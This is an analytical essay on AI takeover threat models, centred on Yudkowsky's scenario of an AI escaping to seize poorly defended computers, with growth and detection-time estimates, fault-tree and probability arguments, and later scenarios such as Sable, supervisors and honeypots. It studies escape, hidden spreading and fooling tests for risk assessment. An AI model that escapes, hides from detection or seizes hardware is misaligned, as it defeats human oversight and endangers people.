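Yudkowsky doubted that warnings would lead to a sensible response. He pointed out that even during the Covid pandemic, governments had not hurried to build more vaccine factories. Past computer worms give some support to his view, since Conficker and WannaCry both spread through flaws Microsoft had already patched.

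Owners of valuable GPU servers would probably be the first to improve their defenses after small attacks, because they have the most to lose and can afford security staff. Household devices would stay about as vulnerable as they are now. By the time an AI could attempt a takeover on Yudkowsky's scale, the computers still open to it might be mainly those too weak to help it think.

### Racing for the same computers

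*What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a forum post from around 2010, argues that an AI might still dominate the world even if self-improvement hit a hard limit in hardware or software well before the AI became all-powerful. AIs that grow smarter as they capture more of the Internet are unlikely to grow at the same pace. The first to reach a given size would probably outgrow its rivals until it had taken over, even if its abilities were modest.

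Whether a lead widens in this way depends on how the network grows. If every captured computer helps to capture others at a constant rate, growth is exponential, and an AI with twice as many computers as its rival will keep exactly twice as many. The lead widens only if each machine in a bigger network also captures others faster. Suppose that the AI's skill at capturing computers rises with the fourth root of its computing power, which fits Yudkowsky's guess. An AI with twice as many machines would then grow about 19 per cent faster than its rival, which is not a crushing advantage.

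A head start matters more when networks grow faster. A network that doubles every hour and starts ten hours early will be about a thousand times as large as its rival. If both double every three days, the same ten hours give a lead of only 10 per cent. But the supply of poorly defended computers is limited, and the first AI can lock others out. An AI that started with one machine and doubled every three days would hold two million after about nine weeks. If it began two or three months before its rivals, it could therefore take most of the supply, provided nobody stopped it.

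Even if the AI won that race, it would still be behind in computing power, since two million television boxes and routers together match only about 200 H100s. One commenter on the post expected machine intelligence to start in huge server farms, which he thought were five to ten years ahead of desktop computers. AI did develop roughly there, so the post's argument applies better to companies competing for chips than to an AI taking over neglected devices.

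### Leads and detection times in 2026

Test results give a rough idea of how far apart AI developers are. In METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, OpenAI's and Anthropic's older models failed in the same way and their newer ones made similar progress, so the two companies seem close. Their models differed more in Palisade's tests of a narrower skill, where Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working model more than twice as often as GPT-5.4.

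In the same tests, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded as often as GPT-5.4 and about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released six months before Palisade published its results. The comparison is imperfect because the Claude models were installing a larger model than Qwen3.6-27B was. Even so, it suggests that open-weight models are months behind the leading models on this skill, whereas an AI on a million gaming PCs would need to be years ahead of its rivals in algorithms.

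Public models may misrepresent the gap between companies, because companies also have stronger models that they have not released. A lead could also grow. If the leading company's research ran twice as fast as everyone else's, its lead would grow each year by as much progress as its rivals make in a year. METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled, but the estimate covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether the company is pulling away or its rivals have sped up too.

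Whether one AI could pull ahead also depends on how soon people would notice. Mandiant found that individual companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. An AI that spreads would probably be noticed sooner, because it breaks into many places and only one of them has to raise the alarm. The table assumes that the AI starts from a single machine and that each intrusion is equally likely to be detected on any given day, with a median of ten days.

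| Time to double | Machines held when the first detection is due | Time since the start | Further time to reach 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 240 | 8 hours | 13 hours |
| 3 days | about 4 | 6 days | 8 weeks |

A response that took about two days, as the one to the Morris worm did, would come too late for the faster AI but in plenty of time for the slower one. The row for the faster AI matches the best copying times in Palisade's laboratory, where researchers gave the model the address of a vulnerable server. The row for the slower AI is closer to what Zhou and Freeman expect of a worm built on small models, and to the two months Conficker took to reach 9 million machines.

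Mandiant's figure comes from companies, and many households would never notice an intruder. An AI that kept to home devices could therefore go undetected for much longer than the table suggests. Defenders' use of AI would change little here, because many of these devices no longer get updates.

People watch the powerful computers, so an AI that avoids attention has to make do with weak ones. It could avoid this tradeoff if its algorithms were already years ahead of everyone else's, but then its lead would come from the algorithms, and it would hardly need the stolen computers.

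## Hard takeoff as a pathway to catastrophe

An AI that got far ahead of its rivals would cause a catastrophe only if it also had goals that conflict with people's and enough power to pursue them against resistance. Bostrom calls that much power a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources that would let an AI dominate the world completely. Yudkowsky's scenario describes how an AI might gain that power. His argument that its goals would be harmful is in his other writing, so a reader could accept every step of the takeoff and still expect it to end well.

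### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, laid out the argument as a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The accident sits at the top, and each layer shows what could bring about the layer above it. An AND gate requires everything beneath it to happen, while an OR gate requires only one thing. In their tree, the accident is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that grew out of a self-improving "seed AI". Six conditions must all hold:

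1. A takeoff can produce superintelligence.
2. People build a seed AI capable of one.
3. Containment fails.
4. People try to give the AI safe goals and fail, or never try.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

The first three conditions give the AI a decisive strategic advantage, and the others determine how it uses that advantage. Some writers doubt condition 5 because they expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to become cooperative. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro countered that even an AI built to play chess well might hoard the world's resources to play better. Bostrom thought nothing could deter an AI that already had a decisive advantage. If so, condition 6 follows from the first three.

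Yudkowsky's AI fits the "self-improvement specialist" type of seed AI fairly well. This type is worse than people at most things but good at programming and AI research. Its takeoff belongs under condition 3, where the tree separates hard takeoffs from soft ones. Either kind can come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Yudkowsky's scenario is a hard takeoff through more hardware, because the AI seizes the Internet's poorly defended computers.

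Barrett and Baum mention a very similar idea in a footnote. They write that someone might argue an AI is unlikely to gain hardware gradually, because if it can get more than its designers intended, it can probably get much or all of the world's hardware at once. They don't endorse this argument, and the evidence from 2026 counts against it. In tests, AI worms spread over hours or weeks, and the machines that are easiest to capture are bad at running AI. An AI that broke out today would more likely add hardware gradually.

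The scenario also fits the tree imperfectly. The tree joins hardware and software with an OR gate, so either is enough for a takeoff, but an AI whose self-improvement has stalled needs the hardware to start improving its software again. The tree also places the AI's escape after it becomes superintelligent, whereas Yudkowsky's AI escapes while it is still mediocre, and the escape causes its takeoff. Measures that keep a weak AI away from other people's computers would therefore matter more here than the tree suggests.

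Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if people fail to contain the finished superintelligence, but then restate this as requiring both failures. They must mean both, since without a takeoff there is no superintelligence to contain. The difference would matter to anyone estimating the probability. If each failure had a 50 per cent chance, independent of the other, the chance of both would be 25 per cent and the chance of at least one would be 75 per cent.

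Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they thought the inputs were too uncertain, and they left the numbers to later research. Their tree can therefore show which combinations of events lead to catastrophe, but not how likely any of them is.

### Multiplying the conditions

Catastrophe requires six conditions to hold, so it is less likely than any one of them. How much less likely depends on whether the conditions tend to occur together. A hard takeoff makes two of them more likely, the failure of containment and the failure to give the AI safe goals. Some researchers would train an AI towards safe goals while it grows, but Barrett and Baum point out that this works only in a soft takeoff. They expect the same of one containment method, which is to improve people's abilities so that they can keep up with the AI.

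The numbers in this table are invented to show the effect:

| Takeoff | Share of takeoffs | Containment fails | Safe goals fail | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Soft | 80% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| All takeoffs | 100% | 34% | 34% | 19% |

The chance of both failures is 19 per cent because they cluster in hard takeoffs. Multiplying their average chances, 34 per cent each, would give only 12 per cent. If each of the other four conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance, the chance of catastrophe would be about 8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent from multiplying the averages.

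In this example, hard takeoffs are a fifth of all takeoffs but account for more than four fifths of the cases in which both safeguards fail. This is a decent reason to study hard takeoff even if it is unlikely. The conclusion depends on the example's assumption about how much more dangerous a hard takeoff is than a soft one.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) avoids the mistake by estimating the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. His argument concerns AIs that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best people at tasks such as science or strategy. The first three premises are that it becomes feasible to build such AIs by 2070; that there are strong incentives to do so; and that safe versions are much harder to build than versions that only look attractive to use. The other three are that some of the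 unsafe AIs seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage; that this grows until they have permanently disempowered nearly everyone; and that the result is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of all this at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later. A small change in each premise can double the total. Six premises at 61 per cent each multiply to about 5 per cent, and at 68 per cent each to about 10. Hardly anyone can tell 61 per cent from 68 per cent in questions like these, so such totals are only a rough guide.

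### Catastrophe without a hard takeoff

Carlsmith distinguishes five ideas that people often conflate: a takeoff can be fast, it can break with past trends, it can leave one actor far ahead, AI can drive explosive growth in AI, and a single system can repeatedly improve itself. Yudkowsky's scenario has all five features, but Carlsmith's premises don't assume any of them or mention a hard takeoff.

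Carlsmith worries more about AIs that people choose to use than about the kind in Yudkowsky's scenario. He imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or win elections in exchange for food and entertainment, but they would seize power if they got a good chance. Many people would know this, yet in a pandemic somebody would put them to work anyway. Carlsmith thinks competition could likewise push companies and governments to use AI despite knowing the danger.

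Carlsmith considers escape from a test environment possible, but a smaller part of the risk. The break-ins by models during tests in 2026 make escape look somewhat more likely than it did in 2021, although those models were trying to finish an exercise.

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala objected to basing the case for catastrophic AI risk on any single story. Most discussions described an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics correctly replied that such a specific story has many details that could be wrong. Sotala also thought that focusing on it could make people miss other dangers.

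He therefore lists alternatives at each step. An AI might escape, or its owners might release it to make money or because they trust it. Or they might keep it confined but follow its advice so closely that it is in charge anyway. The AI might be superintelligent, or just very good at something dangerous, such as biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people.

Sotala adds a lower level of power, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause serious damage on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. An AI with this advantage could do terrible harm and still lose. It might even attack knowing it would probably lose, if it expected a rival AI to act first and leave it with a worse chance.

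If the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario captured millions of computers but never took off, it would have no decisive advantage, and most of its machines would be too weak to help it think. But it could still use them to attack other computers, including those that power, transport and food production depend on. Whether this would amount to a major advantage depends on which systems the AI could reach. Defenders have dealt with large botnets many times, but never with one that could plan its own attacks.

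Having several routes to catastrophe raises the total risk, but by less if the routes share a requirement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five independent routes each have a 5 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 23 per cent. Now suppose that all five require AIs to have harmful goals, that the chance of this is 10 per cent, and that each route then has an independent 50 per cent chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the total falls to just under 10 per cent. Dependence lowers the total here because any one route is enough, whereas it raises the risk when a catastrophe requires every condition to hold.

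### Where the 2008 scenario stands among the others

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort several dozen possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by who or what is to blame. They divide AI into narrow, young and mature. Young AI is somewhat above human level and already improving itself, but still weak enough for its owners and rivals to threaten it. In one stage, "hidden AI", it has escaped to the Internet but cannot yet take over.

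Yudkowsky's AI would enter that stage early. When it starts breaking into computers, it may have more in common with their narrow AI viruses, which could infect huge numbers of machines but not improve themselves. It becomes a hidden AI in the full sense only if the captured machines restart its progress.

Turchin and Denkenberger give two reasons why hiding is a poor way to take off. The owners probably still have the original program, so they can run a copy of the AI and use it against the escaped one. And an AI that works with its owners needn't spend effort on hiding and fighting. They conclude that a hard takeoff is more likely to start with an AI that cooperates, perhaps until it is far too strong to stop. This is a good objection to the captured-computers story, because a cooperative AI would also get much better hardware. It applies less well to a flatlined AI whose owners have lost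 interest and won't give it more hardware.

They also estimate how little time an escaped AI would have before a rival appeared. If about 100 teams are all within two years of one another and their successes are evenly spaced, a new AI arrives roughly every seven days. The first AI might then provoke a war or release a crude biological weapon, because it has no time for a more sophisticated plan. The even spacing is a guess, and far fewer than 100 teams are close to the lead in 2026, so the gap could be much longer. Still, if a rival could arrive within days, an AI that needs weeks to capture enough computers might face one before it finished.

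Several other scenarios leave out the sudden jump. Christiano described a world in which people hand more and more decisions to AIs trained on crude measures of success, such as reported crime, until people can no longer correct the AIs. In a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, progress is quick, and many AIs are in use throughout the economy. One of them then buys more hardware, improves faster and pulls ahead until nobody can resist it. This is close to Yudkowsky's legal variant, except that the AI takes longer to gain power through its purchases.

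Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance how likely each of several kinds of scenario was to be the cause if AI did bring about an existential catastrophe. On average, the researchers gave 16 per cent to a single AI that quickly becomes superintelligent, a category that includes Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI seizing poorly defended computers. They gave 34 per cent to two slower kinds of takeover that Christiano had described, 26 per cent to war and misuse, and most of the remainder to other scenarios. The survey dates from around 2021, before AI had begun to speed up AI research noticeably.

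### The case for a soft takeoff

Brian Tomasik, a writer on the prevention of suffering, once leaned towards Yudkowsky's view but changed his mind in 2014. He explains why in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. A friend had pointed out how much computing power a human-level mind would need. Tomasik also noticed that almost all advances in AI had been small, and that even the most important ones might halve a program's error rate rather than make the program thousands of times better.

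His most original argument is that progress should slow down when an AI starts to improve itself, although people expect it to speed up. It is usually easier to improve something much less intelligent than yourself than something equally intelligent, so AI should improve fastest while much cleverer humans are designing it. Once it has to improve itself, it has no superior mind to copy from.

This is a reason to expect each improvement to be harder than the last, but it ignores that an AI improving itself also becomes a better designer, while human designers don't get cleverer when their AI does. Tomasik accepts that speed and copying are perhaps the best arguments for a hard takeoff. He replies that an AI thinking 10,000 times as fast as a person would do the work of 10,000 engineers, and the world would probably already have more AI developers than that. But he concedes that, given enough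 hardware, the AI could copy itself until its copies outnumbered them.

Tomasik also argues that by the time a human-level AI arrived, weaker AIs would already be everywhere, and people would use them to defend themselves. AI has so far spread in much this way, with coding assistants in wide use long before any AI could do all of a researcher's job.

The roboticist J. Storrs Hall had argued that an AI would do better to sell its services than to try to outgrow the whole world economy by itself. Tomasik doesn't find this entirely reassuring. He agrees that becoming popular software would be a good way for an AI to spread, but adds that it might then hack computers worldwide. He suggests that an AI no smarter than a person might be able to take control of human infrastructure by copying itself over the Internet, and writes that "No 'foom' is required." *Why AI may not foom* similarly treats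 an AI that quickly hacks many computers as worth worrying about even if a hard takeoff is impossible. Both therefore take the hacking in Yudkowsky's scenario seriously while doubting the hard takeoff.

### Would an AI build a stronger successor?

The economist Joshua Gans offers a different reason for optimism. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything owned by anyone weaker. An AI that wants to make paperclips begins with no strength and can pay to acquire some. If it reaches strength y, its net gain is

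F(y) − c(y)

where F(y) is everything owned by people weaker than y, and c(y) is the cost of becoming that strong. The AI keeps growing as long as a little more strength brings in more than it costs.

For example, if wealth is spread evenly over strengths from 0 to 1 and the cost is y², the AI stops at y = 0.5, having robbed the weaker half of the population. If the cost is only 0.4·y², it takes everything. Gans adds that the AI must be able to rob the weakest at no cost, because it needs their resources before it can rob anyone stronger. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the weakest would be poorly defended computers.

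Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. To gain power, the paperclip AI must switch on an AI whose goal is gaining power. The new AI would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would want the same resources. The paperclip AI would foresee this and leave the power-seeking AI off, for much the same reasons that people worry about switching on a paperclip AI. The paperclip AI would still use research AIs, because they cannot take anything from it.

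Gans makes a good point about building new minds, but his conclusion depends mostly on his assumptions. He admits that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals, and he regards this as the main question for AI researchers to settle. His AI must also be clever enough to foresee the problem. An AI that improves itself haphazardly, as in Yudkowsky's default case, would have the problem Gans describes but fail to notice it.

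Capturing computers avoids most of this difficulty, because running the same program on more machines does not create a successor with different goals. The AI might hesitate later, for the reason Gans gives, when it uses those machines to train a stronger system.

### A fast takeoff that goes well

Sarma argues that a fast takeoff need not be violent. Takeoff speed measures how quickly the AI becomes more intelligent, not how quickly the world changes, though the word "explosion" makes people imagine sudden upheaval. If its makers gave it the right goals, a more intelligent AI would act with more care and insight. Sarma concludes that a hard takeoff of well-designed AI would be less disruptive than a soft one, in which less capable AIs would spend years changing the world.

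The argument is sound if the AI starts with good goals, but a hard takeoff gives people no time to check whether it does. The argument may also be wrong about the takeoff itself. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a young AI under pressure would behave almost the same way whether its goals were good or bad, because it must first survive and gain power. A benevolent AI might do less harm along the way if this didn't endanger its success. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario takes over other people's computers before it is superintelligent, so the superior insight Sarma describes would come too late to guide that decision.

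### From captured computers to Sable

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its central story is about Sable, an AI made by a fictional company called Galvanic.

Sable starts with far more hardware than the AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a retelling, Sable runs on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours. Each GPU produces a hundred vectors (the lists of numbers Sable thinks in) per second, for a total of more than a trillion. If each vector were worth one word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think as many words. If Sable's GPUs were as fast as H100s, their combined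 raw speed would be about four times that of a million gaming PCs and a thousand times that of two million television boxes and routers.

Sable doesn't have to steal these GPUs, because its developer, Galvanic, supplies them. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares remark that Galvanic could have chosen not to wire so many together. A resource bonanza from the developer is much more realistic in 2026 than a haul of neglected PCs, and one company's decision could prevent it.

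Sable also faces more opposition. Yudkowsky mentions no guards on the cluster where the 2008 AI runs, while Galvanic uses AI supervisors and honeypots, traps that tempt an AI to misbehave where its makers can see. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, also on the book's website, explains that readers might otherwise think Sable succeeded only because its makers were reckless. Unlike the 2008 AI, which rewrites its own code, Sable doesn't retrain itself. It knows that Galvanic will do more training.

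Yudkowsky still considered a hard takeoff possible when he and Soares wrote the slower story. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, another page on the website, explains that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible version. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible and gone straight to superintelligence, which they consider entirely plausible. By 2025, then, Yudkowsky's argument that AI would kill everyone did not depend on a sudden takeoff.

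### Looking back in 2026

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 reasons why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Christiano replied a week later, agreeing with about half of it. In the spring of 2026, a reviewer compared the list with the AI of the time and concluded that Christiano's views had held up better. Christiano had expected AIs to learn from many short tasks and to speed up fields such as programming while people still worked closely with them. The sharp gain in ability on which several of Yudkowsky's points depend had not happened. The reviewer also complained that phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" made Yudkowsky's warnings almost impossible to test.

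Others defended Yudkowsky in the discussion that followed. One commenter suggested that risk may stay near zero while ability rises steadily, then climb once an AI can fool its tests. Each new model would seem safe until one turned out to be dangerous, even without a jump in ability. This is plausible, but it differs from Yudkowsky's 2008 claim, which centered on a jump in ability.

Another participant recalled that in about 2018 he rejected the idea of an AI that improves itself within days or months before anyone has seen anything remotely comparable. People now told him that Yudkowsky's side had only refused to rule this out. "Hard Takeoff" mostly supports them on the scenario of captured computers, which Yudkowsky hedged, but he was much more confident about hard takeoff in general.

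According to one participant, Christiano had also lowered his probability of a slow takeoff, as measured by world output, from about two in three to 40 per cent. The reappraisal also came before METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. It fairly describes the years up to early 2026, when progress was mostly smooth, but smooth progress that keeps getting faster can still end in a takeoff too quick for people to manage.

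### Thresholds for self-improvement and self-replication

AI companies now treat parts of the 2008 scenario as risks to test for. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "high" threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. It reaches the "critical" threshold if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, and another would be progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

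The second sign is better suited to a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff lasting days or weeks, the AI would be superintelligent before the several months had passed. A company worried about that case has to rely on tests of what a model can do before it starts speeding up research. The results can be hard to agree on, as METR's review of Anthropic's July 2026 models showed.

The same version of OpenAI's framework puts self-replication in a separate group of abilities that need more study and have no such thresholds. This made some sense in 2025, when models still struggled to install themselves on new machines. But Yudkowsky's AI combines self-replication with self-improvement. It improves itself too slowly to cause alarm, until its moderate skill at breaking into computers gives it the hardware to speed up. A company that tested each ability separately could find both below the level of concern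 and miss their combined effect.
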